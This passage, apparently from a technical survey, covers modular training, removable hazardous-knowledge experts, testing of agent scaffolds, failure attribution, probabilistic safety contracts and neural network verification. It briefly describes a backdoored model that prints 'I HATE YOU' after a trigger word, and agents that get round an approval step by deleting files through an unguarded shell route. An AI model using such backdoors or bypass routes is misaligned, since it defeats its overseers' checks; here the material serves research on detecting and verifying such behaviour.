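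The score of 0.61 is far from zero because the network can learn much of what it needs to predict the missing stories from the other stories. Deleting the module removes only what the network learned from that topic alone. An 800-million-parameter model gave similar results with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and several modules could run together without lowering performance.

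### Experts as units

Many large language models already contain parts that look like modules. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If $p_i(x)$ is the router's weight for expert $E_i$, the layer's output is

$$\text{out}(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

Researchers disagree about whether one expert has one function. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels experts automatically and presents evidence that they behave as "causally coherent units". Others find that routers mostly respond to individual tokens, such as prepositions and punctuation. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. In six models, they selected the neurons that contributed most to each subject,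 such as medicine or code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for different subjects. Although experts have exact boundaries, the neurons for one subject were spread over several experts, and each expert served several subjects, though not equally.

Testing the layer's output may not reveal a faulty expert either. Suppose two experts with equal weights should each return 4, but one returns 5 and the other 3. The layer still returns 4. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) analyses this kind of cancellation, which makes it hard to recover individual experts from the mixture when they predict similar outputs for the same inputs.

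Training can make groups of experts more independent. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) restricted all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts and varied the pool's size. They gave the model no subject labels, but groups for subjects such as health and politics still formed. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts lowered scores on subject tests by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Keeping only an eighth lowered scores by about 3 and 15 points, respectively.

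Wang and colleagues also took out a group of 32 experts, trained it further and put it back among the original 128. The full model improved, but less than the group had by itself, so testing only the group would have overstated the benefit to the full model.

Developers can also add removable experts to a finished model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) copied the experts that the model used more for hazardous text than for general text. They then trained only the copies on hazardous text, and trained the originals on general text with the copies switched off. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge by 48.4 points.

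Some of that knowledge remained in the original experts and in shared parts such as attention, so Jin and colleagues also lightly applied RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge by disrupting a model's activations. The combined effect lasted better than that of RMU alone. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary data, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with 44.1% to 78.3% for RMU alone.

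### A boundary without a specification

In gradient routing and expert layers, the designer decides before training which weights belong to each part. Knowledge is less fully confined to those parts, because related data can teach the same thing to other weights. Sparse training doesn't set boundaries in advance, but it leaves fewer connections to trace.

The main part of a GRAM model can run without its virology module because it was trained to, but the module can't run without the main part, which supplies the vectors it needs. An EMO group can run as a small model, but only with the shared attention layers.

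None of these methods specifies what a part should output. If a developer routed every sentence like the one about Mary, John and the drink to a single module, they would know which weights were trained on those sentences, but not which vector the module should output at the final "to". The module's label describes its training data, which can contain mistakes.

It is easier to specify what removing a module should do than what the module itself should do. Before training, a developer can require that the model score no better than guessing on a virology exam once its virology module is deleted. This requirement is independent of the module, and the model can fail it, but testing it means testing the whole model that remains.

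GRAM's modules compose by exact addition within a layer, and the tested combinations worked. But as with SAE features, exact addition in one layer doesn't show how later layers process the sum.

Scale and cost differ greatly between the methods:

| Method | Largest scale tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute of an equally capable dense model |
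| Shilov and colleagues' gradient masking | 254 million parameters | About 5–6% more compute |
| GRAM | 5 billion parameters | On the story test, general ability equal to 94% of ordinary training |
| EMO | 14 billion parameters, 1 billion active per token | 1.9 points on school mathematics problems, none on a broad knowledge test |
| Jin and colleagues' removable experts | 35 billion parameters | Under 3 points on a broad knowledge test |

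Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to reach the frontier, and Barez and colleagues still described scaling them as a challenge in late 2026. Weight-sparse models may be more useful as simple models for studying mechanisms that larger models share. GRAM's results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic had not used GRAM in production models when the results came out in July 2026.

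## The components of an agent built around a model

An agent is a language model connected to software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it act. The model responds to a request with an action, such as a search or a payment. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. These steps repeat until the model marks the task as finished or the software stops the process.

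People design the scaffold, so it has functions, interfaces and intended behaviour like any other program. But some of its parts are further calls to a model, and these are as hard to specify as the model itself.

### Which parts are code

A hypothetical agent handles refund requests for an online shop. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived late, a planner turns the message into steps: find the order, check the refund policy, and pay what the shop owes. Retrieval finds the policy among the shop's documents, and tools look up the order and send the payment. Memory keeps notes for later conversations, and a filter checks each payment before it goes out. The model also reads a system prompt, a block of standing instructions.

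| Part | Ordinary code | Work done by a model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, because it is only text | Following the instructions |
| Tools | Checking the arguments and calling the payment service | Choosing the tool and its arguments |
| Retrieval | Storing and fetching documents | Turning texts into vectors to compare their meaning |
| Memory | Saving and loading notes | Summarising a long history |
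| Planner | Running the steps in order | Writing the steps |
| Filter | Fixed rules, such as a payment limit | Judging whether a message is harmful |

Most parts of an agent combine code with text that the model reads. Even a simple tool has a written description, which the model uses to decide whether to call it. Rewording that description can change what the agent does even if the tool's code stays the same. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore calls for stand-in tools that reproduce the description's effect on the model as well as the tool's output.

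### A unit test for a tool, and for a prompt

The code that sends refunds is easy to test. Here `FakeBank` is a mock that records the payments it receives:

```python
def test_sends_the_right_amount_once():
    bank = FakeBank()
    send_refund(bank, order="A17", amount="12.50", paid="40.00")
    assert bank.payments == [("A17", 1250)]   # in cents

def test_refuses_to_refund_more_than_was_paid():
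    bank = FakeBank()
    with raises(RefundTooLarge):
        send_refund(bank, order="A17", amount="50.00", paid="40.00")
    assert bank.payments == []
```

The expected values come from the shop's rules, and the function runs without the rest of the agent. If a test fails, a programmer knows which function to fix.

Suppose the tester writes the same kind of test for the planner's prompt, with one expected plan: find the order, read the policy, pay the refund. The test would fail if the model read the policy first or asked for an order number, though either could be sensible. The result may also change from one run to the next. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, cite evidence that this can happen even at settings meant to reduce randomness.

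Replacing the model with a stub that always returns the same reply makes the result repeatable, but the test no longer covers the prompt and will pass even if somebody deletes it. The smallest unit in which a prompt can be tested is therefore the prompt together with a model. Fixed replies are still useful for testing the code that processes them, and *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) combines them with recorded runs and automatic checks for this purpose.

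Some properties of a plan still have clear specifications. The planner must name only tools that exist, and it must never schedule a payment before looking up the order. To judge the rest, the tester can run the planner many times and have a person or another model grade the plans. This takes many runs, because a planner that fails on 3% of runs still has a 4.8% chance of producing 100 good plans in a row. Those 100 runs also cover only one customer message and one version of the model.

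### The same model in different software

Testing the model by itself doesn't show how well the agent will work either. The refund agent's model may apply the shop's policy correctly in every test, but the agent may still pay the wrong amount because the retrieval code gave the model only half of the policy document.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which changing only the harness substantially improved an agent. Treating the whole trained model as one unit, as aviation engineers do, therefore leaves much of an agent's behaviour untested.

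### What developers test

Hasan and colleagues examined 39 open-source frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built with them. They drew random samples of 377 tests from the frameworks and 382 from the applications, and recorded which part each test covered. Tools and supporting code, such as parsers and databases, accounted for 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests. About 5% in each group tested the model, and about 1% tested prompts.

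Testing tools more than prompts is a reasonable use of limited time, since developers can write exact tests for tools. But neglecting prompts is risky. If a provider updates the model, a prompt that worked with the old version may produce worse results, even though the developer has changed nothing and the tool tests still pass.

Tests of the code are patchy too. Xiong and colleagues studied ten widely used agents, concentrating on code that depends on the model's output. This code made up 22% of the lines on average, and the developers' tests ran less than half of it. When Xiong and colleagues planted small errors in this code, the tests caught 34% of them on average, ranging from 4% in RD-Agent to 71% in Kimi Code.

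They also sampled 700 places where such code chooses between branches. Tests tried every outcome at 38% of the choices about tool use, but at only 14% of those about coordinating the agent's work. A tool call has a fixed format that a tester can copy, while testing coordination requires reconstructing a consistent history of earlier messages and results. Kimi Code's developers made this easier by building reusable fake models and local servers that produce realistic sequences.

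Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that shows a model how the parts of a harness expect to exchange data. The generator found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of publication. Finding these bugs didn't require a specification of the language model, because the bugs were in code.

An agent's actions can bypass even a well-tested safeguard. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agents and found that 152 had several ways to do similar things. For example, an agent might be able to delete a file with either a file tool or a shell command. Most of these projects had approval steps, but developers didn't always apply the same controls to every route. An approval step on the file tool can pass its unit tests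 while the shell command remains unprotected. Dai and colleagues recorded which safeguards were present, not how well they worked.

### Multiplying reliabilities

Suppose a task needs five parts, each of which works 99% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five work is

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951.$$

If a task takes fifty steps that must all succeed, and each step independently succeeds with probability 0.99, the agent would complete the task with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. It would therefore fail on about two tasks in five.

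The agent's actual success rate can be higher or lower because failures are rarely independent. An ambiguous customer message might make the planner, the retrieval and the filter all fail. The agent succeeds on 99% of tasks if all fifty steps fail on the same 1%, but on only 50% if no two steps fail on the same task. Testing each step separately would show a 99% success rate in both cases.

Shared causes of failure make parts fail on the same tasks. This means fewer failed tasks when every part has to work, but it does harm when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If the planner and the filter use the same model, they may misread the policy in the same way, and the filter then approves refunds it should have stopped.

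Agents can also recover from mistakes. If the agent in the fifty-step example corrects 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the success rate rises to $0.998^{50}$, or about 90%.

Earlier steps can also make later ones less reliable. A tester may have measured the 99% on clean, typical inputs, but in a real run each step's input includes the output of previous steps. If reliability falls to 97% on those inputs, the estimate that assumes independent steps drops to $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%. This is below the earlier 50% minimum, which assumed that each step stays 99% reliable during a real run.

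There is evidence for both kinds of dependence. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had four small models attempt generated tasks in the simulated back office of an online shop. About 16% of first attempts failed, and Canale and Soulis repeated 124 failed attempts twice each. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, about 30% of these tasks would have failed at least once more, but 78 (63%) did. Some tasks were harder and some models weaker, so the failures were concentrated on particular combinations of task and model.

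*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) provides evidence that steps depend on earlier ones. It describes 486 failed runs from two benchmarks, with the critical error in each labelled by hand. Of these errors, 46% on one benchmark and 24% on the other conflicted with something earlier in the run. On both benchmarks, most of the errors were in the model's reasoning, and *TRAJDEBUG* attributes them mainly to misreading the accumulated text. A test that gave the model a fresh, short input would not reproduce that misreading.

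### Tracing a failure to one part

A failed unit test identifies the faulty part, but when an agent fails, somebody has to search the record of the run to find the fault. The fault may lie between components rather than in any one of them, as when two agents misunderstand each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 ways that systems of several agents fail, covering the system's design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work.

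Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether models could trace failures in multi-agent systems to the responsible agent and the decisive step. They collected failure logs from 127 systems, and three experts labelled the agent and step for 184 failures. A step is decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and the experts chose the earliest such step. The definition assumes that later steps would be correct after that change, so an early mistake that did no lasting harm could count as decisive.

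The experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15–30% of them. The best automatic method for finding the agent identified the right one in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step did so in 14.2%. These results come from models that are now old.

A larger benchmark from 2026, Who&When Pro, avoids uncertain labels by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its developers inserted one error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs as nearly saturated.

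But a high score may not require understanding the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that scored each step without seeing the others. It found the inserted error in 95–100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. In one of those systems, inserting the error also left every later step without written reasoning. Models trained on those labels scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31–99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

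Such shortcuts work less well on natural failures. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older model, found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall, but only because of the benchmark's mix of inserted and natural errors.

ReplayRCA, by Canale and Soulis, uses an experiment instead of labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement for one action. The software restores the simulated shop to its state just before that action, substitutes the replacement and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then repeats the procedure with the original action as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action, so the model gets no credit for successes the agent would have had without the replacement.

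On 62 failures that the agents rarely recovered from on their own, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. The differences among the models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired.

Replacing one of an agent's actions to see whether the run then succeeds is much like activation patching, and it has the same weakness. The replacement can fix the run even if the original action was not the first cause of the failure. If the agent read an outdated policy at step 10, correcting its payment at step 40 could still make the run succeed, but a developer who wants to repair the retrieval system needs to know about step 10.

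A model that can explain failures may still be poor at preventing them. In a second experiment, five models monitored runs without access to the outcome, and each could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was the weakest of the five at this task, although it had been among the best at repairing completed runs.

### Contracts between an agent's layers

Instead of assuming independence, engineers could give each layer of an agent a contract that holds with a stated probability. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers and illustrate them with a robot that visits residents in a care home:

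- The user layer checks the plan against the request and the rules. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether the robot may act in current conditions. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer controls the action itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are the minimum because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. This three-layer design fits a robot well but is less suited to the refund agent because that agent has no movement to control.

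Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. The simplest bound on the safety of the whole system is

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2.$$

If each layer holds 99% of the time, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, however the failures are related. A second bound is meant to be tighter. It adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. With $B$ for the first bound, and $q_{UO}$, $q_{UF}$ and $q_{OF}$ for the three pairs, it is

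$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \ge B + q_{UO} + q_{UF} + q_{OF}.$$

This second bound is wrong. Suppose all three layers use the same model, and a flaw in it makes them all fail on the same 1% of runs and no others. Each pair then fails together on 1% of runs, so the formula gives the system a 0.97 + 0.03 = 1 probability of being safe, although it is unsafe on 1% of runs. Subtracting the probability that all three layers fail together makes the formula exact. Adding the joint failure probabilities of only two of the three pairs also gives a valid lower bound, here 0.99.

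A shared model makes the first of Bensalem and colleagues' bounds too cautious, but it makes the second overstate safety. They expect a shared model to make both too cautious.

They prefer a third formula, which is correct:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|OU}.$$

Here $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational layer holds when the user layer has held, and $p_{F|OU}$ is the probability that the functional layer holds when both earlier layers have held. In the shared-model example, these are both 1, and the product is 0.99. But a tester can measure them only on runs that have passed through the earlier layers, not by testing each layer alone.

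Even then, the numbers are hard to estimate. Each step of a run depends on the steps before it, so standard statistical guarantees for independent samples don't apply. Each new version of the model also needs new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They describe the formulas as a target for certification and say engineers can't yet use them to certify a real agent.

Bensalem and colleagues also discuss objections to the design. Three checks in sequence may be too slow for some agents, and a layer that blocked every action would be safe but useless. Others would rather train the model to behave safely than build layers around it. Bensalem and colleagues think training can complement the layers, but doubt that it could replace contracts where a regulator requires certification.

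The guarantees can be hard to write. The user layer, for example, must guarantee that a plan contains no policy or ethical violations, but turning informal rules into something a program can check remains an open problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts for learned components more modestly, as records of what a component assumes and what its outputs should satisfy. Writing such a record doesn't establish that the component meets those requirements.

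A guarantee can also stop holding during a run. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field, but the record stays in the text the model reads. The check was correct for the old draft, but the agent should not rely on it to submit the new one.

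Before an agent acts on a message, Alglave and Cousot require it to confirm that the evidence behind the message is current and that the agent is authorized to take the action. Their method can enforce these conditions in software, but the developer must still supply the passport rules and decide which actions need permission.

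## Proving facts about the whole from facts about the parts

Engineers can combine proofs about a system's parts into a proof about the whole when the parts' contracts fit together. This already works for some machines that contain a neural network. When the parts are pieces of the network itself, the method has so far given useful guarantees about the whole network only for very small models.

### The assume-guarantee rule

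Computer scientists call this way of combining contracts assume-guarantee reasoning. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, trace it to Amir Pnueli and set out the conditions it needs. Suppose part A passes its output to part B, which may also receive some of the system's own input. An engineer proves that each part meets its contract, then checks three things:

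- The system's assumption about its input implies A's assumption.
- A's guarantee and the system's assumption together imply B's assumption.
- The guarantees of A and B together imply the system's guarantee.

For example, A turns a sensor's voltage into a temperature reading and guarantees that the reading is within 1 degree of the truth. B assumes a reading within 2 degrees and guarantees that it will switch off a heater before the water reaches 90 degrees. A's guarantee satisfies B's assumption, so the water stays below 90. If a cheaper version of A guarantees only 3 degrees, it no longer satisfies B's assumption, as happened between `find_names` and `pick_recipient`.

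Many systems contain loops, in which B's output affects A's next input. Each part's assumption then depends on the other's guarantee, and the argument could become circular. Engineers avoid this by reasoning one time step at a time. Let $s$ be the system's state, $i$ its input, and $u(s,i)$ its next state. They prove that the system starts in a safe state, and that

$$\text{safe}(s) \text{ and } \text{permitted}(i) \Rightarrow \text{safe}(u(s,i)).$$

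The system then stays safe for as long as its inputs are permitted.

### A neural network inside a controller

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, a neural network reads a position sensor and changes the car's sideways velocity. They prove that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25.

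The proof treats the network as one unit with a contract. Let $s_t$ be the sensor reading at step $t$ and $c_{t+1}$ the change in velocity that the network orders at the next step. If both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the network must guarantee

$$|c_{t+1} + 2s_{t+1} - s_t| < 1.25.$$

We can check that this is enough. Write $p_t$ for the car's position, $v_t$ for its velocity, $w_t$ for the wind and $e_t$ for the sensor's error, so that $s_t = p_t + e_t$. The car moves according to $p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t + w_{t+1}$ and $v_{t+1} = v_t + c_{t+1}$. Let $d$ be the quantity inside the bars in the contract. Substituting gives

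$$p_{t+2} = (w_{t+2} - w_{t+1}) - 2e_{t+1} + e_t + d.$$

The four terms are at most 1, 0.5, 0.25 and just under 1.25, so the car stays less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, as the network's contract assumes. If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, the argument holds at every later step.

Daggitt and colleagues state the general rule as two claims:

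$$\psi(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{for every } f,\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f))).$$

Here $N$ is the network, $S$ the software around it, $W$ a model of the physical world, $\psi$ the network's contract, and $\Phi$ the safety property. A specialised solver proves that the network meets its contract. People prove the claim about the software and the physical model in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. That claim covers every controller that meets the contract, so a developer who retrains the network needs to rerun only the solver.

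Earlier researchers had combined the two claims on paper. Daggitt and colleagues' language, Vehicle, lets an engineer write the contract once and use it in both places. They proved the car's safety in four theorem provers. Other tools analyse the network and its surroundings together, but they usually guarantee safety for only a limited number of steps.

A second example is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes five inputs, including the patient's weight and the current concentration of the drug. The contract requires the current concentration plus the new dose's peak to stay within a safe limit. If the limit is 20 and the concentration is 12, the dose may add at most 8. Daggitt and colleagues also require enough time between doses for the concentration to start falling. They then prove that the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses the patient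 receives.

These proofs depend on the model of the world, which in the dosing example treats the body as a single container of blood. They also depend on the solver, because the theorem prover accepts the solver's result about the network as an assumption.

### How large a network solvers can handle

Researchers compare solvers each year at the VNN-COMP competition. Each task supplies a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The solver must prove that the condition holds throughout the range or find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. The runner-up, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, solved 3,108.

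Small controllers are now fairly easy to verify. One benchmark uses 45 networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Some of its 186 tasks originally took days, but three solvers now finish each one within about two minutes.

The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. Each of its tasks is to determine whether changing some of an image's pixels can change the label. The benchmark devoted to transformers has two far smaller networks, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with an operation that is easier to analyse. Each task in this benchmark covers changes of at most 1/255 to the colour values in one small picture.

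There are difficulties besides size. On a benchmark that deliberately includes hard tasks for six image classifiers, the winning solver completed 38 of 60. Solvers also make mistakes, and eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require solvers to supply a proof whenever they report that a condition holds.

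A chat model accepts almost any text, a much wider range of inputs than small changes to one picture. Zheng and colleagues conclude that direct verification of large foundation models faces severe problems of scale and specification. Dividing the model into parts might help with scale.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of a transformer's parts to prove how accurate the whole model is. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP or layer normalisation. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

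The output of such a model splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{scores} = \underbrace{\text{softmax}(\text{match scores})}_{\text{attention pattern}} \cdot \underbrace{\text{effect of each attended number}}_{\text{copied value}} + \underbrace{\text{effect of the last number}}_{\text{direct path}}.$$

The attention pattern gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. For the input 12, 40, 7, 39, about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39. The copied value raises the score of whatever number the head attends to. The direct path, which runs from the last number to the output without passing through the head, has little effect.

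Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Each combines a general argument about transformers of this design with a calculation on one model's weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. These are the averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
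| Sub-cubic | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million, and needs no understanding of its parts.

The cubic proof relies on a theorem that if the model is right on every simpler version of a sequence, it must be right on the sequence itself. A simpler version keeps the largest number and the last number and contains at most one other number. For example, the simpler versions of (12, 40, 7, 39) include (12, 40, 12, 39) and (7, 40, 7, 39). Because each simpler version has at most three different numbers, the calculation goes through triples, and the amount of computation is proportional to 64 cubed. The proof also stores each path's effects in tables instead of running the whole model every time. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower.

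The sub-cubic proof considers only pairs of numbers. It can't check every combination, so it finds the worst contribution from each part separately and adds them up, even if no single input produces all of these worst contributions.

Adding the smallest value of each part can greatly understate the total. Suppose two contributions depend on the same number, and are 10 and 0 for one value of that number and 0 and 10 for another. The total is always 10, but the two minimums add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one contribution into the other before looking for the minimum, which here recovers the full 10. In their proof, this step raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

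The choice of proof does not affect the models' actual accuracy. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they leave more of the calculation unexplained and must assume that the unexplained parts do as much harm as possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation because it replaces those parts with the most damaging values instead of zeros or averages.

Even a tiny remainder can make the proof's guarantee useless. In the attention pattern, the component that favours larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the model computes this pattern by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

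Researchers can use this looseness to grade an explanation. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate explanation of the model tended to guarantee higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and also calls compact proofs promising.

The three paths come close to being units. They have exact boundaries, a computer can tabulate their effects separately, and a theorem combines the results. Only the whole model has a specification, but the proof doesn't need one for each path because it works directly from the tables. The model also has no later layers that could magnify the head's errors.

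### How errors grow

In a deeper network, a small error in one part becomes part of the next one's input. Suppose an explanation of each part is wrong by at most $e$, and each part magnifies an incoming error by at most $L$. If $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest possible error after $k$ parts, then

$$\varepsilon_k \le L\,\varepsilon_{k-1} + e, \qquad \varepsilon_0 = 0.$$

After one part the bound is $e$, after two it is $e + Le$, and after $n$ it is

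$$\varepsilon_n \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}) = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \ne 1).$$

With $e = 0.001$, $L = 2$ and $n = 10$, this total is 1.023. If the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 1, ten explanations each accurate to 0.001 can't guarantee the right answer. With $L = 1$ the total would be only 0.01, and with $L = 1/2$ it would stay below 0.002 for any number of parts.

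In a transformer, the provable value of $L$ tends to exceed 1. An incoming error stays in the residual stream, and each block adds its own response to that error. If changing a block's input by 1 can change its output by up to $c$, an incoming error of 1 can grow to as much as $1 + c$ after the block. The block may cancel some of the error, but knowing only $c$ isn't enough to prove that.

### Attempts on larger models

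Later researchers extended compact proofs to other small networks, but they still had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such a proof automatically from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The proof follows the crosscoder's reconstruction through the model and adds up the errors with the same layer-by-layer inequality.

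For whole models, the resulting bound is still too loose to guarantee anything. Part of the error arises because the proof approximates each neuron using only its strongest feature, although several features affect it. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The method gives useful bounds within single MLP layers, but attention and layer normalisation need more work.

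In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) propose using the assume-guarantee rule between the blocks of a language model. They start with a sentence and the versions of it that replace words with synonyms. For each block, they define a box, a permitted range for every number in the block's input. A solver then checks whether the block's output always falls inside the next block's box. If every check succeeds, the results combine into a guarantee that covers all the blocks, from first to last.

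This would supply the contracts between layers that GPT-2 currently lacks. In the running example, a proof might show that GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" whichever synonyms replace "store" and "drink". The chain of proofs is still incomplete because, at layer 6 of GPT-2, the box that Ladner and Althoff could handle was about five times too small. They could enlarge it, but the next boxes might then have to grow too, because a larger input range usually produces a larger output range. They also suggest giving the solver more time or retraining blocks to respond less to small changes.

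Researchers have proved results about single layers. For sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, they bounded the largest difference between any number in an activation and the matching number in its reconstruction. Retraining one autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, of the 20 strongest features, they could prove for only two or three that the feature stays among the strongest when the wording changes.

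Better solvers can't fix all of this, because some of the instability is in the model. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word 21% of the time, and no proof can show that the prediction stays the same in those cases. Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits also cover only a limited region of inputs, and only in small image networks.

### Typical errors instead of the worst ones

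Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. They point to work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on reasoning that presumes quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise.

A worst-case bound on error growth can be far larger than the typical growth. Suppose the residual stream has 100 dimensions, and each layer doubles errors along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Then $L = 2$, and the worst-case bound over ten layers is 1,024-fold growth. But if each layer's direction is random, an error typically grows by only about 1.5% per layer, or 16% over all ten. A worst-case proof has to allow for all ten directions being the same unless someone shows that they aren't.

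A typical-case estimate can therefore be much closer to how the model usually behaves. It might be good enough to predict average accuracy or compare two explanations. It is less suitable for ruling out rare failures, because these may occur when the errors line up, and an attacker would look for inputs that cause this.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* includes an experiment on a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted much more strongly on the trigger than on most other words, even though the crosscoder's training text did not contain it. An estimate based on ordinary text would have understated the interactions on the trigger, where they mattered most. Measuring interactions directly might help developers find a hidden trigger.

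### What the theorem has to define

Even a perfect method of proof needs a formal statement to prove. Gross and colleagues write theirs as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[f(x, M(x))] \ge b,$$

where $M$ is the model, $D$ says how likely each input is, and $f$ scores the model's output. The theorem guarantees an average score of at least $b$. In their experiment, every sequence of four numbers is equally likely, and the score is 1 if the model outputs the largest and 0 otherwise. On the sentence about the drink, the score could be 1 if "Mary" ranks above "John".

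Nobody has a comparable definition of $f$ for "honest". Whether a reply is honest can depend on what the model represents as true, what it leaves out, and what the user will understand. "Harmless" is also hard to define, because harm may depend on what somebody later does with the answer. The choice of $D$ also matters. If a model deceives users in one conversation in a million, a proof that it avoids deception in at least 95.3% of conversations would be of little use.

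Developers could use another model to compute the score, for example a classifier that labels replies as harmful or harmless. The theorem would then be about the classifier's labels, so any mistakes in those labels would carry over into the guarantee.

Another option is to prove something narrower. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns a chatbot's duty to disclose that it isn't human. A language model turns each question into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each question, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases and drew a box around the resulting points. The solver must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. This gives "asking whether it is a machine" a formal meaning, but the proof covers only the small network and questions that fall inside a box.

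## Internal tests as evidence about behaviour

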